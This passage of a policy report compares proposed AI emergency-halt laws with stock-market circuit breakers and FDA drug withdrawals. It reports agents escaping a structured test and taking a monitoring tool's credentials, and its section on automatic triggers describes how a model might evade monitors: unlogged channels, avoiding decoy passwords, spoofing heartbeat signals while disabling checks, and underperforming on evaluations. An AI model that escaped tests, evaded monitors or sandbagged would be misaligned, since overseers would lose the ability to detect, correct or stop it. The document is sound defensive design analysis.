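A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the halt stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that took the full 48 hours and heard nothing would therefore be refused seven days after the order, which is as long as the entire hypothetical hospital crisis. It can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. This arrangement works well when a halt is needed, because no appeal can delay it. But a company wrongly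 halted could lose a week's business before anyone outside the department had looked at its case.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The department must give notice and offer a hearing before it fines anyone. A headline published alongside Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. Not all of that comes from one model, but a large developer could plausibly earn more from a popular model than the fine would cost. A civil suit by the Attorney General may be the stronger sanction, because a judge could order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refused.

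### Where the Kill Switch text falls short

The bill would probably not have authorised a government halt in either of the main cases of 2026. In June, nobody had shown that Fable had concealed anything, pursued a goal of its own or hurt anyone. Researchers had found a weakness by testing it, and the bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws.)

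The July incident is a harder case because OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, so the exclusion might protect the company even though the damage was on Hugging Face's servers. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another firm's systems are no longer in one. The bill does not define "other structured testing." Adding one sentence that ends the exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test would settle the question.

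The Secretary also cannot order a halt until an incident "has occurred". If the agents in the hospital case had escaped their operator's control, officials could act as soon as they knew. But if criminals were directing the agents, the theft of passwords alone might not qualify, and the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill's passage on graduated measures has better wording, "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, but there it governs only what companies must be able to do. Using that wording in the emergency power would let the Secretary order a temporary halt before the harm, but it would also lead to more wrongful halts.

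None of the four listed actions stops a training run. Government lawyers could argue that because the order "may include" those actions, it may also include others. The developer's lawyers would answer that all four concern a system already in use. Both arguments have some merit, and resolving the dispute could take most of the time available.

The reporting deadline is even longer, at 15 days after a company becomes aware of a covered incident. That is more than twice the length of the crisis the power is meant to handle. California already does better by combining the same 15-day rule with a 24-hour deadline for telling law enforcement if an incident presents an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

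The bill's clause on minor breaches treats a violation as never having happened if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The drafters presumably wanted to spare companies from fines over trifles. Read literally, the clause would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed throughout a week-long emergency and worked again three weeks later. Limiting the clause to routine duties and excluding emergency orders would burden honest companies very little.

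The bill contains no expiry clause, so an order lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court strikes it down. It also does not specify who can issue an order in the Secretary's place. General federal law on vacant offices would supply an acting Secretary in many cases, but a company facing the loss of its main product would have good reason to question that person's authority.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

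Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to committee on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an emergency power that avoids several of the faults above. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The power would apply to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would cover training runs and models with no customers.

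The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. These thresholds are higher than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary could act on a forecast, before anyone has died. The Secretary could also start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

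*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require large developers to give the government the names and contact details of a first, second and third person to call, which could save hours. Government-licensed outside assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary "as soon as practicable" and within 72 hours, but that limit is long if the whole crisis lasts a week.

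This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would have a single procedure to prepare for, and officials would find it much harder to improvise as they did in June. But if the Secretary of Commerce were absent or unwilling to act, no other department could step in. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". Most of its provisions concern reports and audits, which is useful for a halt authority because officials are likely to lack evidence.

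Anthropic's draft bill resembles it in several ways. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers might pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

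Under Anthropic's draft, the department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Tech Times UK adds that the draft would bar other departments from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use under the framework. Critics especially attacked the threshold of 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that one description called them "viscerally angry". Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, but said it would revise the draft.

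The threshold is an odd thing to single out, since the FRONTIER Act's is almost the same, and the judge's role matters more. In June, a judge would have made the government show its evidence to a neutral party, which Anthropic says was missing. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary, so the delay would come earlier, while officials turned early and disputed signs into a case that could persuade a court. If evaluators also used their full 72 hours, nearly half of a week-long crisis would pass before the department began drafting. A provisional order that took effect immediately, with a judge reviewing it within a few days, would keep most of what Anthropic wants without delaying the halt.

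### Newer proposals in Congress and California

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and count these as the three serious bills under consideration. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding rules on audits, transparency and incident reports.

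The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's halt power as "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger". The Secretary of Commerce would get that authority almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could probably order halts without much of the testing meant to show when one is needed. That still seems better than delaying the emergency power until the other measures are ready, provided that early orders are short.

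Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing reduces the number of dangerous models that reach the public and need stopping. It helps less with a model that passes its tests and misbehaves later, or that escapes during the tests, so a licensing law still needs an emergency power beside it.

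*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. A power to block releases would not affect models already in use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes it as a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, enforced by a new cabinet department. The ban would set out in advance what is prohibited, but someone would still have to decide quickly whether it covered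 a particular system.

California's proposals are the broadest and the least detailed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop shutdown protocols and have them verified, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, which makes a state order easier to deliver than most. But the state and the federal government could give a developer conflicting instructions, and it would be better to settle which prevails before a crisis than during one.

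### The British amendment

In the United Kingdom, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed adding emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRound, citing Computer Weekly, reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI backed the amendment. It would let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would need equipment that could carry out such an order and would take part in emergency exercises. They would get notice wherever possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, a data centre could resume operating only with monitoring and safeguards in place.

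A power to give orders to data centres would let the government stop a model running on British soil without a foreign developer's cooperation, and it would cover training as well as inference. But an order could also disrupt unrelated services, such as hospital records and payroll, that may be running in the same building.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) leads with the argument that systems "created in the US" would overrun Britain whatever it did at home. That is true of a model whose weights and servers are all abroad, since a British minister could at most cut off local access. The argument is much weaker for a model running or being trained in a British data centre. Andrea Miotti of Control AI draws the opposite conclusion from Britain's dependence on US systems,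 arguing that a country is not sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil.

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI firm RAIDS AI, supports the proposal up to a point. He told TechRound that shutdown powers should be a last resort, because by the time a system has to be switched off, people have already missed the warning signs. What happened in July supports his point, since OpenAI's staff had seen some of those signs for weeks. But people will keep missing signs, and the amendment would provide shutdown powers for those cases.

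### Status in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats take over Congress in January, which may help the bills backed mostly by Democrats, though a Republican president would still have to sign them. California Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office the same month, and the recommendations there will advance only if his successor and the legislature take them up.

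| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Grounds | What the power reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | A covered incident has occurred | Systems offered to others; training not listed | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version |
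| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger | Dangerous models, including before release | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | No approval, or a model judged dangerous | Mainly release | Announced 3 December |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Federal government, extent of power undecided in September | Model judged unsafe | Release | No published text by mid-September |
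| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use | Anthropic promised a revision in October |
| California recommendations | The state | Emergency | Immediate shutdown, with a separate cap on self-improvement | Published 18 November; not yet law |
| Sobel amendment, UK | Secretary of State | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | Data centres and AI systems | Government rejected a kill switch in September |

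## Automatic triggers and the record of stock-market circuit breakers

All the bills and proposals of 2026 leave the decision to halt a model to a person, whether a secretary, a regulator or a judge. In the invented hospital crisis, that decision took 60 hours. A designer could instead set a trigger in advance that halts the model whenever some measurement passes a fixed level. The halt would then not depend on anyone being at work or willing to take the blame for stopping a valuable system on a hunch. A rule tied to OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have at least paused the test that the on-call staff let run.

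The drawback is that such a rule fires whenever the number crosses the threshold, whatever the reason, and does nothing if the danger appears elsewhere. Stock exchanges have had both problems since 1988 and have kept good records of them.

### From the 1987 crash to the present rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that trading had broken down in places without a planned halt. The task force wanted exchanges to plan halts in advance rather than rely on the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written jointly by exchanges and trading firms, describes what followed.

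The first rules closed the markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1988 those were falls of about 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices rose but the triggers stayed the same, and by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 per cent. Raising the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997 helped only briefly. The breaker first fired at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October that year, after a fall of 4.54 per cent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, prices dropped again, and at 3:30 the second trigger closed the market for the day.

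The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998, but set them at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the market fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The fall did not trigger the breaker, and even a 10 per cent fall would not have, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32.

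The current levels date from 2012. They are based on how far the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 companies, has fallen from the previous day's close.

| Level | Fall in the index | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 per cent | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13 per cent | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20 per cent | The rest of the day, at any hour |

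Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, made these rules permanent in 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) requires the exchanges to report on every halt within six months, and to review the rules after any fall of more than 5 per cent, even if it triggers no halt.

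AI triggers set as fixed counts would become outdated in the same way as the old points system. If a developer pauses its tests whenever its agents make 1,000 blocked attempts to reach the internet in a day, and later runs ten times as many agents, harmless attempts alone may cross that threshold every day. Counting attempts per thousand tasks would avoid this, although someone would still have to check periodically that the threshold made sense.

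### Stopping, reopening and single shares

During trading hours, the company behind the S&P 500 publishes a new value for the index every second. A central data service compares each value with the three levels and, if the index has crossed one, alerts every exchange and subscriber. The exchange that lists each share then sends out a halt message for it.

After a halt of at least 15 minutes, the exchanges hold reopening auctions, in which they collect buy and sell orders for each share and match them at a single price. No rule sets a deadline for a share to resume trading, and other exchanges wait until its home exchange has reopened it. Since October 2020, index futures have restarted five minutes before shares, which gives traders a price to go by. An AI developer could copy this by restarting a small, closely watched part of its work before the rest.

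Single shares have a separate breaker, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band was originally 5 per cent either way for shares in the main indexes and 10 per cent for most others, and twice as wide near the open and close. A share that reaches the edge enters a "limit state", and if it stays there, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Because the average moves with the price, a share can slide a long way slowly without setting this breaker off. It catches sudden jumps, and the market-wide rule catches the total fall since yesterday. (Trading firms also have stop controls of their own, which Knight Capital notoriously lacked in 2012,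 and the SEC can halt trading by emergency order.)

### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 levels went untested until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Level 1 fired four times in ten days.

| Date | Level 1 reached | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
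| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The breaker worked very well mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. About 5,000 options trades still went through, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades contracts on the index, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the alert. Its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late, after some 4,400 contracts had been traded. A minute's delay hardly matters in an AI crisis lasting days, but a stop that depends on somebody being on a call could take far longer on a Sunday, as it did with the cloud company in the hospital case.

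It is much harder to tell whether the halts calmed anyone. The Working Group thought they did, because price swings eased once trading resumed. The SEC was not persuaded, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with, and because prices normally swing less as the morning goes on. The SEC did conclude that the halts appeared to do no harm.

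Academic work has not settled whether the halts helped. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study on the website of the exchanges' trade association, found that prices stabilised and trading became cheaper after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger. Chen suspects that the market would have been fine without the halts. If so, all four were wrongful halts, which together stopped trading for little more than an hour.

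### China's first week

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent in either direction. If the index moved 7 per cent, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

The breaker was triggered on its first day of use, Monday 4 January. According to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, the first halt came at 1:13 p.m., and trading surged when the market reopened. Seven minutes later the index had fallen 7 per cent and trading ended for the day. On Thursday, DW reported, the second halt was triggered one minute after trading resumed. Shanghai closed at 9:58 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement*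 (2016), after just 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). That night the regulator announced the breaker's suspension, as reported in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker* (2016).

Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing had shrunk for a fifth month, and a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to end. But this news alone is unlikely to explain a rush to sell within a minute of reopening. The two Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, against six in the United States, and the second stopped trading until the next day. Anyone who still held shares when trading resumed therefore had good reason to sell at once. After the US halts of October 1997, people in the industry also suspected that having triggers so close together, with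 the second closing the market, had added to the selling.

### Stale prices on 24 August 2015

The American market-wide breaker probably should have fired on 24 August 2015 but did not. By 9:35 a.m. that Monday, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8 per cent, but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent. The likely reason, according to the SEC's research note on the day (reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*), is that the index took each share's price from its home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the index companies listed there. The index used Friday's closing prices for the rest. S&P has since changed its method to include prices from other exchanges.

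Meanwhile, the single-share breakers halted trading 1,278 times (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the halts (InvestmentNews, *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*). In a study of 462 such funds, published in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 90 were paused. Only 16 of those were paused just once, and one was paused 11 times. With so many of the underlying shares not yet trading, nobody could say what the funds were worth, so their prices swung sharply and set off more pauses.

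Both failures could easily happen with AI. A monitoring system that has lost contact with a model may keep displaying its last reading, which was normal, so a missing or old reading should itself count as a warning. Halts can also spread if one system depends on another. For example, if a developer uses one model to monitor the rest and a trigger pauses that model, the others lose their monitoring, and a rule that stops unmonitored models will then stop all of them.

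### The magnet effect

If traders know that a halt is near, they may sell sooner and so bring it on. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a breaker. Investors who get bad news during a halt can't sell their shares, which is a serious risk when nobody knows what the shares are worth. As the price falls towards the trigger, a halt becomes more likely and holding shares becomes less attractive. Some investors sell, and others will buy only at a lower price. This pushes the price closer to the trigger, so the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

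Trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 is consistent with the model. As the market approached a trigger, large falls became more common, people traded more, and price swings grew at an increasing rate. However, falling markets are often turbulent for other reasons.

Other studies disagree about the magnet effect. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most of these concern limits on single shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Many of the older ones used only end-of-day prices, which cannot reveal a rush in the last few minutes before a halt. Sifat and Mohamad consider the question open. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined German and Spanish shares minute by minute and found no effect, whether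 or not the exchange published its limits.

Even the Chinese evidence is mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that index futures were no more volatile when a halt was imminent, but sudden price jumps became more likely. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) covered a small group of Chinese shares that were rising towards their own price ceilings. On one measure, the magnet effect of those ceilings was six times as strong when the whole market was close to a halt.

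The Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March but recovered before reaching the 7 per cent trigger, and on 16 March it fell more than 12 per cent without reaching the 13 per cent trigger. This is some evidence against the effect, but it comes from a handful of days, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. Together, the studies suggest that the effect exists in some markets, and it is probably worst where the trigger is tight and the halt long, as in China. Chen advises setting wider triggers in markets that are normally volatile and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a falling price.

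Frightened sellers in a stock market push down the prices that trigger a halt. People may be able to affect an AI trigger in the same way, depending on the signal it uses. If a developer's trigger is unusual use of computing power, customers who rush to finish their work before an expected halt will push the reading up, but they can't affect how often a model tries to break out of a test. Designers should prefer signals that bystanders can't affect. A short first pause also gives people less reason to rush.

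### What could stand in for the price index

An outside company calculates the S&P 500 every second from public prices, using a published method. No measurement of AI currently has these advantages. An AI trigger would have to rely on less regular signals, most of which the developer controls.

Developers usually test dangerous abilities inside a sandbox, a closed-off set of computers, where they can log every connection a model tries to make. Blocked attempts to leave the sandbox are a noisy signal, since a model doing an ordinary programming task will often try to download missing software. A connection that reaches an unapproved machine outside is much rarer and would justify an immediate pause. The developer does the measuring and could reduce the number of alerts by approving more destinations. A model could evade detection by connecting through an approved machine or a channel that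 nobody is logging.

**Unexplained use of credentials or computing power.** Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. Unusual use alone produces many false alarms, because staff log in at strange hours and forget to register their jobs. A developer can get far fewer false alarms by planting decoy passwords that no employee has any reason to use. An attempt to log in with one almost certainly means something is wrong, although the intruder may be a person. But a model that has stolen a real password will look like the password's owner, and it may avoid the decoys. Computing power is easier for outsiders to check, because cloud companies already meter it for billing. But a cloud company cannot tell what a job is for, and a developer could describe almost any job as planned. A model could also keep its jobs small enough to pass unnoticed.

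**Failure of a monitoring channel.** A monitoring system can send a short "still working" message every minute to the developer's security team and to someone outside the company, with the model stopped automatically if the messages stop. Most interruptions will be ordinary faults or maintenance, though an attacker could also stop the model by cutting a cable. Engineers can measure how often faults and maintenance interrupt the messages, and add a second channel to reduce these interruptions. The messages prove only that something is sending them, so a model with access to the monitoring system could keep sending them while it disabled the checks. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool in July. A careless developer could also switch off slow or expensive checks while the messages continued. One remedy is to plant a harmless imitation of bad behaviour at random times and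 see whether the monitor reports it.

**Evaluation scores.** Developers and outside testers run models through standard tasks to measure abilities such as breaking into computers. Scores vary with the wording of the task, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts. A full set of tests can take days, which is too slow to catch an intrusion under way. Scores are better suited to training, where a developer would pause at a checkpoint if the model scored above a set level. They are also the easiest of these signals to game. A developer can test halfheartedly or train the model to do worse on the particular tasks, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. An outside tester who keeps the tasks secret makes it harder for the developer to cheat but does little to stop the model from holding back.

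The best triggers for an automatic pause are probably an unapproved outside connection, the use of a decoy password and a monitor that stops reporting. Each can fire within minutes and has a fairly clear meaning. Sending the raw logs to an outside body as well would make it harder for a developer to redefine a signal after it had fired. None of these triggers would have helped much with Fable in June, when the evidence was a report from another company's researchers that somebody had to read and interpret.

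### Nine false alarms a year

Suppose a developer checks one of these signals every hour, and the check gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the developer should expect about nine false alarms. If real emergencies happen once every two years and the signal catches them all, there will be 17 or 18 false alarms for each real one.

The downtime those alarms cause depends almost entirely on how long each halt lasts. If each alarm pauses the model for thirty minutes, the developer loses four to five hours a year. If each halt lasted eighteen days, as Fable's did, the model would be off for more than five months of the year. Companies would soon drop such a rule, and regulators could not defend it.

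Requiring two signals before a pause would reduce false alarms but miss more real emergencies. If each signal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in any hour and the two were independent, both would give a false alarm in the same hour about once in 114 years. But they would rarely be independent, because a single network fault could silence the monitor and make ordinary logins look strange at the same moment. If each signal catches 80 per cent of real emergencies and the two fail independently, requiring both catches only 64 per cent. It seems better to let one signal start a short pause and to look for the second while the model is stopped.

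The case for making the pause automatic and leaving anything longer to a person is that a machine can stop a model at three on a Sunday morning, before anyone has worked out what is happening, but is much worse at telling a broken cable from a break-in. A duty engineer with the logs open can often do that in half an hour. The pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and if the alarm is real, it keeps the damage from growing while the engineer investigates. An attacker who sets off the trigger on purpose gets only a thirty-minute pause.

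The engineer has to be there. About three quarters of the hours in a week are outside a forty-hour working week, so six or seven of the nine false alarms would probably come when the office was empty. People also learn to dismiss alarms that are often false. The developer should record the reason each time someone ends a pause, and an outsider should read those records.

An automatic pause also needs a default for when nobody responds to the alarm. Stock exchanges reopen after 15 minutes by default, because keeping a healthy market closed is itself harmful. For a research run inside a developer's own data centre, staying paused is a better default, since it does little more than leave chips idle and delay the work. A public model that many people rely on could resume answering questions, with its agents still cut off from the internet until someone has reviewed the alarm.

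## Deciding on thin evidence and the record of emergency drug withdrawals

After an automatic pause, someone has to decide whether the model should stay off. They will probably have a few reports and no agreed explanation, and the company will probably think nothing is wrong. Drug regulators often face the same problem, because some of the first deaths reported among a medicine's users may be coincidences.

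### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to notify the manufacturer and offer a hearing before it withdraws approval of a drug, under *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The health secretary can suspend the approval immediately by finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the company can then have an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, although the governing statute, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets an acting secretary make it.

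Phenformin, a diabetes pill, is the only drug that a secretary has removed in this way, according to Meinert in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*. Meinert helped run a trial that stopped giving patients phenformin in 1971, after more of them had died than in any other treatment group. The drug could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market.

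A consumer group petitioned the secretary to use the emergency power on 22 April 1977. The secretary signed the order on 25 July and allowed 90 days for patients to change treatment, so general sales ended on 23 October, six months after the petition. Officials expected the ordinary procedure to take six to twelve months from July. The emergency power was faster, but still far too slow for a crisis lasting days.

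FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 people a month. The secretary did not have to settle on a figure within that range, because if four deaths a month were too many for a drug that most patients could replace, any higher number was too. The secretary also considered what would happen to patients who lost the drug, and whether a milder measure would work. The manufacturers wanted to rely on new warning labels, but the secretary doubted that labels would reduce use quickly enough.

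Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the order. They argued that much of the evidence was years old, so there could hardly be an emergency. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran ruled that an imminent hazard does not have to be a crisis. A "substantial likelihood" of serious harm before the ordinary proceedings could finish was enough, even though respectable scientists disagreed about the drug.

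The doctors and patients also objected to the 90-day delay and to an arrangement that kept phenformin available to the few people who needed it. Corcoran found both reasonable, and doubted that Congress had meant the power to be used only immediately and completely. An AI authority would benefit from this flexibility in writing. It could then, for example, stop a model's agents within the hour while giving hospitals a few days to move their work elsewhere.

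### Why regulators ask before they order

Margaret Heckler, a later health secretary, received a similar petition about two arthritis drugs. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she took seven months to decide against using the power and asked for new labels instead. The FDA said it might reconsider if doctors kept prescribing the drugs for the wrong purposes. Regulators often back a request with a threat in this way. Formal withdrawals for safety reasons are uncommon, according to RAPS's *How often does FDA withdraw drugs*, and companies usually stop selling a drug before regulators order its withdrawal.

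Forcing a company to withdraw a drug can take years. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* describes how the maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, fought its withdrawal for two and a half years with petitions, appeals and requests for extensions. The FDA had reviewed the drug for approval in only 207 days. Congress has since given the agency a faster withdrawal procedure for some drugs. But FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* describes how the FDA, when it used this procedure against Oncopeptides, still encouraged the company to withdraw its drug voluntarily.

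Drug companies have a good reason to agree when the FDA asks them to stop selling a drug. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a drug's approval generally survives if the manufacturer stops selling it voluntarily, so it can return fairly easily. After an FDA withdrawal, the company has to apply again. In most countries, AI developers have no such approval to protect, so they have less reason to agree to a pause. Legislators could create a similar incentive by letting a developer that pauses when asked restart on easier terms than one that waits for an order.

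The FDA has more discretion over treatments it has not yet approved. It can stop a clinical trial by telephone, with an order called a clinical hold, and explain the order in writing up to 30 days later. A trial involves relatively few patients, and the company has no sales of the treatment to lose. The nearest AI equivalent is a halt to a training run or an internal test, and a legislature could reasonably let officials order one on weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a public model.

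By July 2025, three people had died of liver failure after receiving gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Two of them had received Elevidys, an approved treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the third had been in a trial of a related product. On Friday 18 July the FDA put the related trials on hold and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk, because both Elevidys patients who died had lost that ability. It gave in on Monday and stopped shipping on Tuesday. On 28 July the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk, and in November it limited the drug's approval to them.

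Sarepta had a reasonable argument, and the FDA eventually accepted most of it. But the company's refusal lasted three days, nearly half of a week-long AI crisis. Prometrika's *What is FDA's authority to revoke an approval* notes that the agency also has a stronger power: it can suspend the licence of a biological product, including a gene therapy, if it finds a "danger to health". An AI authority that starts with a request could attach a deadline and have an order ready to sign if the deadline is missed.

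Sometimes a company halts sales before the regulator orders it to. On 28 February 2005, three months after the FDA approved Tysabri for multiple sclerosis, its makers suspended sales because two patients had developed a rare brain infection and one had died. Doctors then re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found one more case, which put the risk at roughly one in 1,000. Many patients were willing to accept that risk, and Tysabri returned in June 2006 for people enrolled in a monitoring programme. The halt left patients without an effective drug for fifteen months, and shares in Biogen Idec, one of the makers, lost more than 40 per cent of their value in a day.

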